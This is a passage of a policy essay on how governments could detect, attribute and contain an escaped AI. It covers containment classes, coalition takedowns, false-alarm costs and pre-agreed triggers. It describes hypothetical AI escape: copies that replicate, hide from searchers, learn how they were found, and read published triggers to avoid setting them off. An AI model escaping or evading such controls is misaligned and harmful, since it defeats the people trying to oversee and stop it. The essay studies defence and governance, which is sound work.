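A more serious limitation of the exercises is that RAND told the players that AI agents were responsible. No agency dissented, no foreign government called the finding a hoax, and the players had certainty within a week, far sooner than governments have agreed on joint accusations after major cyberattacks. The exercises are therefore good evidence of what officials would want to know, but poor evidence of how they would behave if nobody could confirm the cause.

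The players also represented only one government, and the 26 deaths gave them a visible reason to act from the start. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues report which issues came up but not how many players favoured each option, and they describe the results as an initial view.

Many players thought that by the time they knew an AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for almost any response to be effective. RAND wrote that spread into the scenario, so the players' view proves nothing about a real escape, but it explains why they emphasised preparing beforehand so much. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, the ability to analyse a captured AI quickly, and a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. The planned incident channel might become that back channel.

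### How many governments a measure needs

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts ways of containing an AI into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most. Class 1 measures include shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of networks. Class 2 measures are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power. Roughly speaking, the higher the class, the more parties would have to agree.

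| Measure | Class | Who has to agree | Harm if there was no escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop running the model, isolate a suspect data centre | 0 | The developer, the data centre's owner or one government | Lost business, customers cut off |
| Seize servers and search for copies in several countries | 0 or 1 | A few governments whose police already work together, and cloud companies | Accounts closed by mistake, loss of privacy |
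| Shut down cloud regions, cut networks off from one another | 1 | Any government can do it at home, but the AI survives unless the other host countries join in | Days of lost trade, broken supply chains |
| Shut down power and production everywhere | 2 | The major powers | Deaths from lack of food, water and medical care |

A company or a single government can take the cheapest measures without convincing anyone abroad. It can isolate the suspect machines, repair the flaws that the attacker used, and move hospitals and banks to backup systems. If the government is wrong, most of the losses fall on its own citizens and companies, who can complain and seek compensation.

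A few governments acting together can do considerably more. In January 2021 police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took over several hundred servers that controlled Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators rented to other criminals. The police used those servers to send the infected machines an update that removed the malware. They did this without China or Russia, and without a debate at the United Nations. But they had spent about two years preparing, and Emotet was back within ten months.

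The same would probably be true of an escaped AI, since copies in countries outside the coalition could spread again. An incomplete response could still delay the AI. Suppose the copies double every week and the coalition deletes three-quarters of them. The AI would need two weeks to recover its numbers, and longer if it couldn't get back onto the coalition's machines. Two weeks might be enough to convince a government that was waiting for a second piece of evidence, and the coalition would have captured copies to show it. But the AI could learn how the searchers found it and hide the remaining copies better.

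A coalition would need both the United States and China to stop an escaped AI that depended on large AI data centres. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. Gruetzemacher concludes that a country could manage a widely distributed AI only with other countries' cooperation or by violating their sovereignty. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, found that extreme measures one country might try alone, such as a global internet shutdown or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, were unreliable and risky.

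### What a false alarm costs

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November and found no stockpiles, and they wanted several more months to keep looking. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March with a small coalition, over the objections of France, Germany, Russia and China.

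Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in 2005 a presidential commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about its weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one defector, who had been questioned by German intelligence and later admitted lying. Officials had treated several reports that depended on him as if they supported one another. Governments would make the same mistake about an escaped AI if they counted three agencies' reports on the same server logs as three pieces of evidence.

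The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and made later warnings less credible. In August 2013, after the sarin attack near Damascus, British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. David Cameron, the prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. He told MPs that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272. Some MPs voted against him for other reasons, including doubts about what a strike would achieve, but they were also being asked to trust the kind of document that had misled Parliament ten years earlier.

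By early 2022 the United States was warning that Russia would soon invade Ukraine. Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, acknowledged at the Security Council that people were recalling earlier intelligence that had turned out to be wrong, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Several European governments still doubted him, partly because of the faulty intelligence on Iraq. The French military also thought Russia would lose too much in an invasion for it to be worthwhile. Russia invaded a week after Blinken spoke.

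A government that shut down data centres over an escape that had not happened would do similar damage. People at home and abroad would be less likely to believe the next warning, and the next AI might be more capable. Exaggerating a real escape would do some of the same harm. So a government should say how confident it is, even though it may lose some support at the time by admitting uncertainty.

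Precaution can also go wrong without anybody lying. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. More than 200 others on the base had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the programme in December because the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse, in about one in every 100,000 people who received it.

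Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to in March. Production took months, so the government needed to start making the vaccine quickly, but it could have stored the doses until the virus reappeared. Health officials had considered this and rejected it because they feared that flu would spread faster than nurses could vaccinate people.

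After a suspected escape, a government could likewise prepare a shutdown without carrying it out. It could draft the orders, send engineers to the data centres and test the backups for a small fraction of the cost of switching anything off. The officials of 1976 would object that an AI might spread faster than anybody could act on the orders. That is a good reason to rehearse the shutdown and measure how long it takes.

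### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could also agree beforehand on what would trigger a response. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on when to raise the alarm. The report also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. For cyber incidents, *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) had already recommended that governments and companies plan together how they would decide that an incident was serious enough to activate their joint plans.

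Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They ask governments to consider compulsory reporting, to protect whistleblowers and to track computing power. Australia, California and the European Union have since acted on reporting, but none has said what a government must do once it receives a report. Gruetzemacher describes a companion RAND paper by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, as an initial outline that concentrates on the institutions and governance a response would need.

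Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, distinguishes two kinds of emergency. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, though none of them is trying to escape. He recommends handling this with circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI is working against the people trying to stop it. He recommends escalating step by step, with more senior officials authorising each successive step. He would keep every measure in place until somebody has verified that the threat is over, because lifting a shutdown too early would give any hidden copies another chance.

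Gruetzemacher suggests that governments use a class of measures when the damage from the AI roughly equals the damage the measures would do. This keeps the response proportionate, but if officials count only the damage so far, an AI that had just escaped and was hiding would not trigger any measures. Gruetzemacher identifies this period, before the AI has built up backup copies, as a narrow window in which it is still vulnerable. To act then, officials would have to estimate future damage, which the security specialists and Amodei disagree about.

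Gruetzemacher also argues for making shutdowns less harmful, with emergency food supplies and spare power capacity, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. In the earlier example of a $40 billion shutdown that would avert a $100 billion loss, halving the cost would cut the action threshold from 40 to 20 per cent, even if governments' beliefs about the AI stayed the same.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that three events should trigger an immediate international response even if nobody has been hurt: an AI helping somebody make weapons of mass destruction, a model's files being copied out, and a developer losing control. They borrow the idea from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. They think it is justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and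 irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the eventual harm. All three conditions would probably hold after an escape.

The framework was tested on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. Under the framework, five warranted an international response, two an alert and three no action. The one loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, warranted only an alert.

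Two rival governments could adopt similar triggers for emergency action at home without signing a treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that international bodies keep draft commitments ready for particular kinds of AI emergency, because improvising everything would take too long. China has already used a four-phase emergency system for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics, and a Chinese standards committee has adopted a version for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes adding tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and safety measures planned in advance.

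### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

The case for triggers is that governments can hold the debate before a crisis instead of during one, when nobody yet knows whose model will escape. A government that would resist shutting down its own data centres in a crisis may accept the principle in advance. If the trigger is public, each government also has more reason to expect the others to join. An official who acts on it is following a rule, and so has less fear of looking foolish, which was Yudkowsky's point about fire alarms.

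This works well in financial markets. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. People argued about whether the halts helped, but nobody could dispute that the index had fallen that far.

When the trigger for action is a matter of judgement, governments can agree on it and still disagree about whether it has been met, as they did over Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not cooperate. Members agreed on this trigger only because each could interpret it in its own way. Four months later they were bitterly divided over whether Iraq had failed to cooperate and who was entitled to decide.

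A trigger for AI escapes would be open to the same dispute. Under the framework by Gomez and colleagues, governments would first decide whether AI was a cause of the incident, and discard the incident if it was not. A government that blamed human hackers would therefore never reach the question of whether to respond. The framework allows for different levels of confidence, but governments would disagree about those too. Gomez and colleagues warn that a trigger is useless if nobody holds the data to show that it has been met. The company that holds most of the data on an escape may want to avoid a shutdown. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, recommends walking through realistic incidents in advance to find thresholds that people could not apply under time pressure.

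Even so, moving the dispute can help a great deal. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO's members agreed that the attacks would count as an attack on all of them if they proved to have been directed from abroad. The United States briefed its allies on the evidence, and on 2 October NATO announced that the condition had been met. The allies had agreed on the principle within a day and spent the next 20 on a single question of fact. But they trusted the country briefing them, and the treaty let each member decide what help to give.

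Similarly, the European governments that doubted Blinken's warning in 2022 had already agreed to threaten Russia with severe sanctions if it attacked Ukraine. They began imposing the sanctions within days of the invasion, because everybody could see that the condition had been met. An AI escape would be less visible, but governments could set clearer conditions by tying each measure to something investigators could check, such as matching copies of a model's file on servers in two countries. They could reserve the most disruptive measures for the strongest evidence. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, and concedes that officials may be unable to get it quickly. His framework doesn't cover how to verify an escape, so it would help governments only after they had agreed that one had happened, which is the hardest question to settle.

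A government can also accept that a trigger has been met and still not act. In August 2012 Barack Obama described the use of chemical weapons in Syria as a red line. A year later his administration concluded that the Syrian government had crossed it, and he asked Congress for permission to strike instead of ordering the strike himself. The vote never took place because the United States and Russia first agreed on a deal to remove the weapons.

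Finally, an escaped AI could read a published trigger and avoid setting it off. A hostile state could set it off deliberately by planting copies of a rival's model, so that the rival's data centres would have to close. Keeping the trigger secret would prevent some of this, but governments that were not told would not know what the others had promised to do.
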